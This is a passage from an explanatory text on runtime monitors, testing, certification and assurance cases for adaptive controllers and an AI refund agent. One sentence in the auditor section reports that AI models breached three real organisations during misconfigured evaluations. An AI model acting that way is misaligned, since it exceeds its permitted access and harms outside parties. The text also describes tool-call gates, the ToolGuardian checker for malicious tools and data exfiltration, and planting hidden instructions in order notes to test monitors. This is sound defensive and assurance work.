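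### An automatic recovery over Arizona

Runtime assurance has also worked in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which F-16s had carried for less than two years, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

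The pilot was the complex controller here, and the fallback was a single manoeuvre. The rescue is better evidence than a simulation because the aircraft, the dive and the delays were real. But one case doesn't show how often the system fails to act or takes control needlessly.

### Refusal is not always safe

In the customer-service agent, the gate that checks tool calls acts as the monitor, and its usual fallback is to refuse the call. The gate can observe the name and arguments of a proposed call, the order record and the agent's earlier calls, but not whether the customer is telling the truth or what a tool will do internally. It can therefore enforce a rule such as "refunds never exceed the price", but not "pay only honest customers".

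Like default-deny, refusal is safe only if nothing gets worse while the agent does nothing. Suppose the agent tries to exchange a coat by cancelling the old order and then placing a new one. The gate allows the cancellation but refuses the new order because its price now exceeds a limit. The customer is left with no coat on order, although both decisions followed the rules. The gate intervened too late for its fallback to work, like a robot that starts to brake when it can no longer stop in time. The shop could check both steps before allowing either, reserve the new coat before cancelling the old one, or have the gate restore the old order.

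Handing a case to staff can fail too. If staff can handle 50 cases a day and the gate sends them 80, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After ten days, a new case waits six days for an answer.

Irreversible actions are harder still because a single call can take the shop from a safe state to a permanent loss. A monitor that inspects the accounts afterwards can only report the loss, so the gate has to check the call before it runs. For reversible actions, software can carry them out provisionally and discard the result if it breaks a rule, as Tether does with commands in a copy of the file system. The shop can also make payments reversible for a while, for example by holding each refund for an hour before sending the money, which gives slower checks time to finish.

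### ToolGuardian

A gate that checks only a tool's name and arguments cannot verify that the tool does what its description claims. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) checks each tool before the agent may use it, and then checks individual calls against the current task. It collects evidence from the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its effects in a test environment and its source code, and converts this evidence into facts such as "this tool can access the network".

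Their main version applies rules written in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver derives each decision from rules and facts. They compared it with an ordinary program that adds up risk scores and with a language model given the policy as text.

The test set contained eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. Without the source code, all three versions rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. With the source code, they rejected more of both:

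| Version | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Language model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Risk scores | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Legitimate administrative tools also have the powerful functions visible in the source code, such as running other programs. Even the harmless tools that passed this check were admitted only with restrictions.

The check on calls used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence. In one kind of unsafe sequence, the agent reads database records and then updates a project page on an outside service. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they could send private data out of the company. All three versions decided all 20 scenarios correctly. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about sequences from the risk-score program, it allowed four unsafe sequences. Without the explicit rules, the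 language model decided 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly.

The perfect scores are weak evidence because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. They say the result shows that the implementation agrees with the specification, not how well the system would cover real deployments. They also warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The logic rules always give the same answer for the same facts, so a wrong rule or a missing fact makes that answer wrong every time. They recommend adding scenarios from independent authors and formal invariants for the most important properties.

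### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions of a proof still hold, for example by comparing the system's behavior with the model's predictions. In the loop dx/dt = −x + x³ + w, the monitor can estimate the disturbance w by measuring x and dx/dt and calculating dx/dt + x − x³. If the designer has proved the loop safe for disturbances up to 0.3, the monitor should raise an alarm when the estimate approaches that value.

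For an adaptive controller, monitoring the parameters can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring the state. In the parameter drift example, x kept shrinking for about four hours while the gain k drifted towards instability, so a monitor that watched only x would have detected no problem. A monitor with a limit of 20 on k − 1 would have raised an alarm after about 44 minutes, more than three hours before the loop became unstable.

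For a verified neural network, the monitor can check that each input lies inside the region the proof covers. This is easy for positions and speeds but not for photographs or customer messages. The shop can at least detect messages in a language its engineers haven't tested and pass them to staff.

The response to an alarm must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the robot detects that its braking rate has fallen to 1 metre per second squared, braking fully at 6 metres is no longer a safe fallback. A lower speed limit is safer, because at 2 metres per second the robot needs only 3 metres to react and stop on the wet floor.

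A monitor can sometimes work without a model of the environment. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues let an adaptation law choose from a finite set of controllers and try each choice for a fixed period. If the measured signals haven't shrunk enough by the end of that period, with an allowance for disturbances, the monitor disqualifies the controller. Once it has disqualified all of them, it readmits them with a longer trial period and a larger allowance.

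Rosa and colleagues prove that the signals in the monitored loop stay bounded if at least one controller in the set stabilizes the environment, the disturbances are bounded, and the whole state can be inferred from the measurements. In one of Rohrs's examples, the adaptive loop became unstable without the monitor but settled on a stabilizing controller after two switches when the monitor was added. The proof doesn't establish how large the signals may become in the meantime, and Rosa and colleagues warn that they could be too large for practical use.

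### False alarms and missed alarms

If the trial period is short, the monitor may disqualify a good controller before it has had time to work, but a longer period gives a bad controller more time in which it can do damage.

Alarm thresholds require a similar choice. Suppose the robot tests its brakes briefly while it is still far from the wall. The true braking rate is 2 on a dry floor and 1 on a wet one, and the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. One test in 1,000 takes place on a wet floor. In 100,000 tests, 100 of them on wet floors, the designer can expect these results:

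| Alarm if the measured rate is below | False alarms | Wet floors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 620 | 0.6 |
| 1.7 | 6,700 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the monitor detects over 99 per cent of wet floors, but about six in seven alarms are false because wet floors are rare. If each alarm only makes the robot drive more slowly, the designer can accept the false alarms and might even choose 1.7. If each alarm calls an employee, people may start to ignore the alarms.

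Averaging four readings halves the error and makes both kinds of mistake very rare at a threshold of 1.5. This works only if the errors are independent. If a faulty sensor always reads too high, all four readings will be too high, and averaging won't correct them. Averaging also takes time. At ten readings a second, the fourth arrives 0.3 seconds after the first. The robot may move up to 1.2 metres closer to the wall in that time, so it has to begin the test that much earlier.

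## Testing, certification and the assurance case

Testing the refund agent can reveal faults that its designers left out of their model. For example, the payment tool may repeat any call that times out, and so pay some refunds twice. Passing tests prove nothing about untested situations, so designers need to know whether they have chosen enough cases and the right ones.

### Rules, conditions and scenarios

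Test coverage is the share of a system's rules, lines of code or other parts that a set of tests exercises. Suppose the shop's three refund rules now approve verified requests up to $100, escalate verified requests above $100 and up to $500, and refuse unverified ones. The shop tests a verified request for $50, a verified request for $300 and an unverified request for $50. Each test triggers a different rule, so rule coverage is 100 per cent. No rule handles verified requests above $500, but this gap doesn't lower the percentage because coverage counts only existing rules.

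Condition test coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the individual conditions within each rule. Its strict form requires every condition to be true in one test and false in another. The condition "at most $500" has been true in every test so far, so the designer has to add a request for more than $500, which exposes the gap.

Scenario test coverage measures how many kinds of situation the tests include. The run in which a customer verifies, gets an approval, times out and is then paid involves an ordinary amount but an unusual sequence of events. If the shop distinguishes three languages, three session states, three kinds of order and three payment methods, there are 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

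Language models can now write such tests. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write access policies from an application's code, comments and documentation. Other models read the same material and wrote test requests, each with an expected decision to allow or deny. For 53 applications that use Cedar, the tests exercised 56.3–70.2 per cent of the rules, depending on which models wrote the policies and the tests. Pooling the tests from two models raised the range to 70.6–75.3 per cent.

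The tests also evaluated 68.8 to 78.0 per cent of the conditions. This measure is lax because it counts a condition once a test has evaluated it, whether the result is true or false. The shop's first three tests would score 100 per cent on it without trying $600. Reparo generated all the policies behind these figures, so tests of policies written by people might do better or worse.

A test's expected result can also be wrong. Two reviewers judged 93.1 per cent of 130 sampled Cedar tests correct. The policies agreed with the tests on 82.0 to 86.5 per cent of requests. When a policy and a test disagree, Reparo re-examines the test against the evidence and sometimes finds that the test was wrong. It doesn't re-examine tests that agree with the policy, even though both models may have misread the same comment. For this reason, Mostofa and colleagues accept that agreement alone doesn't establish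 correctness.

### Planting faults

A test can exercise a rule without revealing a mistake in it. Mutation testing measures how often this happens. A program makes many copies of the rules, introduces one small fault into each and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies on which at least one test fails.

Suppose the program plants four faults in the refund rules:

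- The first rule covers amounts "below $100" instead of "at most $100".
- The first rule stops at $90.
- The first rule no longer requires verification.
- The last rule escalates instead of refusing.

The shop's three original tests miss the first two faults and catch the others, so the score is 50 per cent even though the tests cover every rule. Adding a test with a verified request for exactly $100 catches both missed faults.

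Some planted faults do not change any decision, so no test can detect them. For example, if the shop still has the redundant rule that approves refunds up to $50, deleting it has no effect. In an analysable language such as Cedar, an equivalence check can identify these faults. If the original and altered rules are not equivalent, the solver returns a request that gets different decisions under the two versions, and this request is the missing test.

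Planting faults around a large language model is more useful than changing its weights at random, because nobody knows which weights correspond to plausible mistakes. Engineers can make a tool return days instead of hours, remove a delivery date, or hide an instruction to pay in the customer's order notes. They can also test a monitor by feeding it a violation and checking that it raises the alarm in time.

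### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose the agent mishandles a fraction p of all cases. The probability that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. This means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would complete 300 runs without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time, which is different from a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

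The formula also shows that testing is impractical for very low failure rates. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of operation, to support a rate below one in a billion per hour. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, says aviation certifiers often want this rate for a system without a backup.

The runs have to be independent. If the shop takes 10 complaints and rewords each one 30 times, the agent may treat all 30 versions of a complaint alike. In the worst case, the 300 runs tell the shop no more than 10 would, which is only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. The runs must also resemble real use. Suppose all 300 are in English, but 10 per cent of customers write in Finnish. If the agent gets every Finnish message wrong, its true failure rate is at least 10 per cent.

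### A controller that changes between runs

Suppose the shop completes 200 clean runs, changes the instructions to its language model, and completes another 100 clean runs. Only the last 100 tested the agent now in service, so they support a failure rate "below 3 per cent". All 300 would support "below 1 per cent" only if the agent had not changed.

An adaptive controller makes this worse because it may keep changing. Suppose an agent adjusts itself every night and gets 10 test runs a day for 30 days. The first 29 versions never fail, but the thirtieth fails in one case out of five. The chance that all 300 runs are clean is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The bound is still correct for the average version, whose failure rate is 0.67 per cent, but customers use version 30, which fails 20 per cent of the time.

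Designers can freeze the controller and test that version. If it has to keep adapting, they can treat a whole period of adaptation as one run. For example, they might simulate 300 separate months, each starting from the same settings with freshly sampled customers, and count a month as a failure if anything goes wrong in it. If no month fails, the bound on the failure rate applies to the adaptation process, provided that real months resemble the simulated ones. Fraudsters may deliberately act in ways that break this assumption.

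A proof can sometimes show that earlier test results remain valid after the rules are edited. For example, if a solver shows that an edit changes no decision on refunds below $100, earlier tests of the rules on those refunds still count. No comparable proof exists for a new version of a large language model.

### Specified and verified before take-off

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, explains that certification processes in civil aviation assume engineers completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before operation. Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, or its predecessor DO-178B, guidance from the American standards body RTCA. They write requirements, derive tests from them and trace every function back to a requirement. If a controller will choose its own parameters in flight,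 they have no final behaviour to trace.

*Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems*, an earlier study for NASA (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013), identifies the requirements as the main difficulty. It argues that mathematical models and formal analysis can supply the evidence that tests can't, if engineers can state complete requirements and constraints for the system.

The same three researchers and a NASA colleague worked this out in a report that the FAA published as TC-16/4, though it is not FAA policy. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, conclude that certification based mainly on tests would probably fail, because there are too many states that the controller could learn. They recommend a structured safety case first, then safety requirements for the whole system, and only then verification of the software. For an adaptive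 flight controller, the requirements would include:

- a proof of stability, together with monitors that check its assumptions in flight;
- a permitted range for every learned parameter, with a fallback if one leaves it;
- conditions for when the controller may adapt;
- a gradual handover between the ordinary and the adaptive controller;
- a dead zone or a similar safeguard, so that the controller doesn't learn from noise.

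Wilkinson and colleagues believe that this approach fits within existing regulations, but they list two things it needs that nobody had. One is a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes, so that one test can stand for many. The other is a measure of how much of the learned state space the verification has covered. Without these, an applicant could follow every step and still have no agreed way to show that the work was complete.

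Jacklin, a NASA researcher, listed the obstacles to certifying adaptive flight control software in 2008. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) condensed the list to five gaps and reported that no such software had yet been certified for commercial airspace. The table uses Nguyen's five gaps as headings and gives Jacklin's reasons and remedies.

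| Gap | Why adaptation causes it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers know only roughly what good adaptation looks like, and the usual stability margins assume fixed gains | New measures of performance, or a narrower task |
| Stability | The proof needs a model of the aircraft, which damage can change, and doesn't guarantee that the controller learns fast enough | Tests of the learning algorithm on invented aircraft with a known right answer |
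| Simulation | There are too many combinations to try, and no agreed standard for realism | Shared benchmarks and programs that search for unstable combinations |
| Monitoring | The controller in flight is no longer quite the one that engineers tested | Tools that estimate its confidence or stability margin during flight |
| Certification plan | No earlier approval exists to copy, and trial-and-error tuning leaves few records | Documented research flights, then a safety case |

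The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Three parameters with five values each need 125 simulations (Jacklin gives 243, which is 3⁵ instead of 5³), and ten need almost 10 million. Adaptation also complicates backups. Safety-critical aircraft software often has two differently written programs that check each other, but two adaptive programs may reach the same result by different routes, so a disagreement before they reach it doesn't show that either is faulty.

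Jacklin's example of a narrower task is an autopilot in Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings from a roll of up to 75 degrees. It was certified as a tool for the pilot, not as an automatic controller that adapts by itself.

The two NASA-linked approaches differ in the evidence they rely on most. Jacklin doubts that Lyapunov proofs will ever satisfy certifiers, partly because few engineers understand them, and expects realistic simulation to provide most of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues want analysis to come first and guide the tests. For a healthy aircraft with a well-understood model, starting with analysis seems better, because their objection to testing, that there are too many combinations to cover, also applies to simulation alone. For a badly damaged aircraft, neither approach has a reliable model to start from.

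### Assumptions about damage

Many proponents want adaptive control so that it can handle damaged aircraft. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, objects that every certification argument needs assumptions about the damage and that useful ones are "almost impossible" to state. Even if engineers assume that the aircraft may lose any part of any one control surface, they still have to know whether the part came off cleanly or is flapping in the wind. Rushby concludes that designers may as well assume an undamaged aircraft, but then the certificate doesn't cover the damage that the adaptive controller is meant to handle.

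Rushby argues that using an ordinary controller until damage occurs doesn't solve this problem, because nobody could certify an automatic switch to the adaptive controller and pilots would never use a manual one. He also rejects some of the cases that proponents cite for adaptive control. For example, he would rather build a better aircraft than use adaptive control to prevent crashes like that of a DC-10 that had lost its hydraulics.

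He sees a use for adaptation in making a healthy aircraft fly more efficiently, inside a Simplex architecture with a crude but certified fallback. An airliner may need as many as 30 separately certified sets of gains, and a fallback that only has to be safe could use fewer. But this doesn't solve the problem of controlling a damaged aircraft, because the certified controller might no longer be able to fly it.

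The shop has a similar difficulty with dishonest customers, because it can't list in advance every way they might deceive a language model. But it can limit how much the model can pay, and that limit doesn't depend on how the deception works.

### Where aviation guidance stands in 2026

Most current drafts don't cover learning in flight. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been working on guidance for machine learning in aircraft since 2019. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition is limited to models that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples and that don't adapt in service. The first edition also excludes functions above assurance level C, whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

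SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish this edition in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A second edition is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EUROCAE expects a study of the gaps in the guidance for these techniques by 30 June 2027.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which it says respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the rules cover systems that assist people or work with them. A blog post, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, adds that the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, but applicants should check this second-hand summary against the proposal itself.

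AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present. Meanwhile, EASA applies its earlier concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project.

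The FAA's published position is less advanced. Its roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. A manufacturer with a frozen network therefore has draft guidance to work from, while one whose controller learns in flight has to negotiate most of its assurance argument case by case.

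### An assurance case for the refund agent

Where no finished standard exists, developers can argue for their particular system. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, observes that standards work well in conservative fields, because they collect experience, and are likely to work less well where innovation outruns it. The shop's assurance case could be as short as this:

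| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claims | (1) Refunds on an order never exceed its price, and every payment goes to a customer who is verified at that moment. (2) The agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 per cent of valid claims. |
| Operating domain | Messages in English or German and claims up to $500. Everything else goes to staff. |
| Rule evidence | A solver finds no gaps or conflicts, and shows that the rules allow only refunds within the manager's limits. |
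| Sequence proof | The running total never exceeds the price, and no reachable state allows payment after a time-out. |
| Monitor | Every hour, software compares the running totals with the payment system's records. If they differ, all refunds go to staff. |
| Tests | The current version handled 300 independently sampled valid claims without a wrongful refusal. The tests catch every planted fault that changes a decision. |
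| Residual doubts | A thief with a stolen password counts as verified. Customers may write in ways that the sample doesn't include. |
| Reassessment | Any change to the model, the rules or the tools. |

For claim 1, the rule evidence covers single decisions and the sequence proof covers whole runs. The monitor checks whether the recorded total equals the money paid, which that proof assumes. The 300 runs are the only evidence for claim 2, because no rule determines whether a language model recognises a valid complaint.

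### How an auditor challenges it

An auditor can begin by looking for harm that could occur even if all the claims are true. For example, if the agent can also issue vouchers, it might refund the full $80 and add an $80 voucher without violating claim 1. The auditor can easily compare the operating domain with the records. If 4 per cent of last month's messages were in French, the auditor can trace some of them to check whether they reached staff.

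To test the rule evidence, the auditor reruns the solver, then adds a bad rule to see whether the check reports it. The auditor also asks whether someone other than the rules' author wrote the manager's limits.

The sequence proof assumes that the software finishes recording one payment before it checks the next, so the auditor tests this by sending two requests at once. The auditor also looks for ways to move money that bypass the gate, such as an old administration page. Assumptions about the test environment need checking too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so the assumption that those evaluations could not affect outside systems was false.

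If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. To check, the auditor can change a running total by one cent in a test copy and time how long the monitor takes to respond. Because the comparison runs hourly, wrong payments can continue for up to an hour. The monitor can therefore limit the damage from a false assumption, but it can't make claim 1 true, since that claim includes the word "never".

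The most important question about a test result is how many attempts came before the one that passed. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developer repeats the 300-run test 20 times with new samples, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 63 per cent. The auditor therefore asks for records of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and for proof that the developer fixed the sampling method before seeing any results.

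Each residual doubt needs an owner who accepted it and can say what evidence would reopen it. The auditor also looks for pieces of evidence that could fail together. Here the rules, the sequence proof and the gate all rely on the same service for the "verified" status. If that service verifies the wrong person, all three fail at once, although the table makes them look independent.

Jacklin's more basic objection is that a safety case may show that the developers followed every best practice without showing that the system is safe. He adds that conventional certification has the same weakness. An assurance case at least lets the auditor identify which step of the argument fails.

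### After a change

The case describes one version of the agent, so the shop needs to know which evidence each change invalidates.

| Change | What the shop must redo | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | The 300 runs | The solver results and the sequence proof, which hold for any model |
| New or edited rule | The solver checks, tests of affected decisions, and any proof that uses the rule | Tests of decisions that a solver shows to be unchanged |
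| New or updated tool | The sequence proof, the monitor's checks and all runs that use the tool | The solver results, if the facts that the rules read keep their meaning |
| Fraud threshold moves within its permitted range | Any failure rate that depends on the threshold | The gap check, if it covered every value in the range |

Tool changes are easy to underestimate because the sequence proof can stop describing the system even when nobody has edited a rule or retrained a model. For example, if an update makes the payment tool repeat calls that time out, the shop can pay one approved refund twice.

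A supplier may update a language model without notice and keep its name, so the shop should specify the model version in its contract where it can. It can also send the agent the same 50 test messages every morning and investigate if the decisions change. Before a new rule takes effect, the shop can replay old conversations through it, as NOMOS does, to find legitimate work the rule would block. An alarm from an assumption monitor is also a reason to investigate, because it can show that the environment has changed even though the agent hasn't.

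### Who has to be audited

No general law requires an independent audit of every AI agent. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, from 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A shop that only uses such a model is not a frontier developer, and an audit of its model supplier wouldn't examine the shop's refund rules, its payment tool or the connection between them.

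California's auditor registry can help a customer find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't by itself require any company to hire one.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties depend on how the system is used. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider makes this assessment itself, without an outside audit. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, and the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

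The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified after deployment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial.

The shop could voluntarily apply the same principle by documenting a permitted range for its fraud threshold, such as 0.60 to 0.85. It would then have to assess the agent across that range, and 300 clean runs at 0.70 would not be enough.
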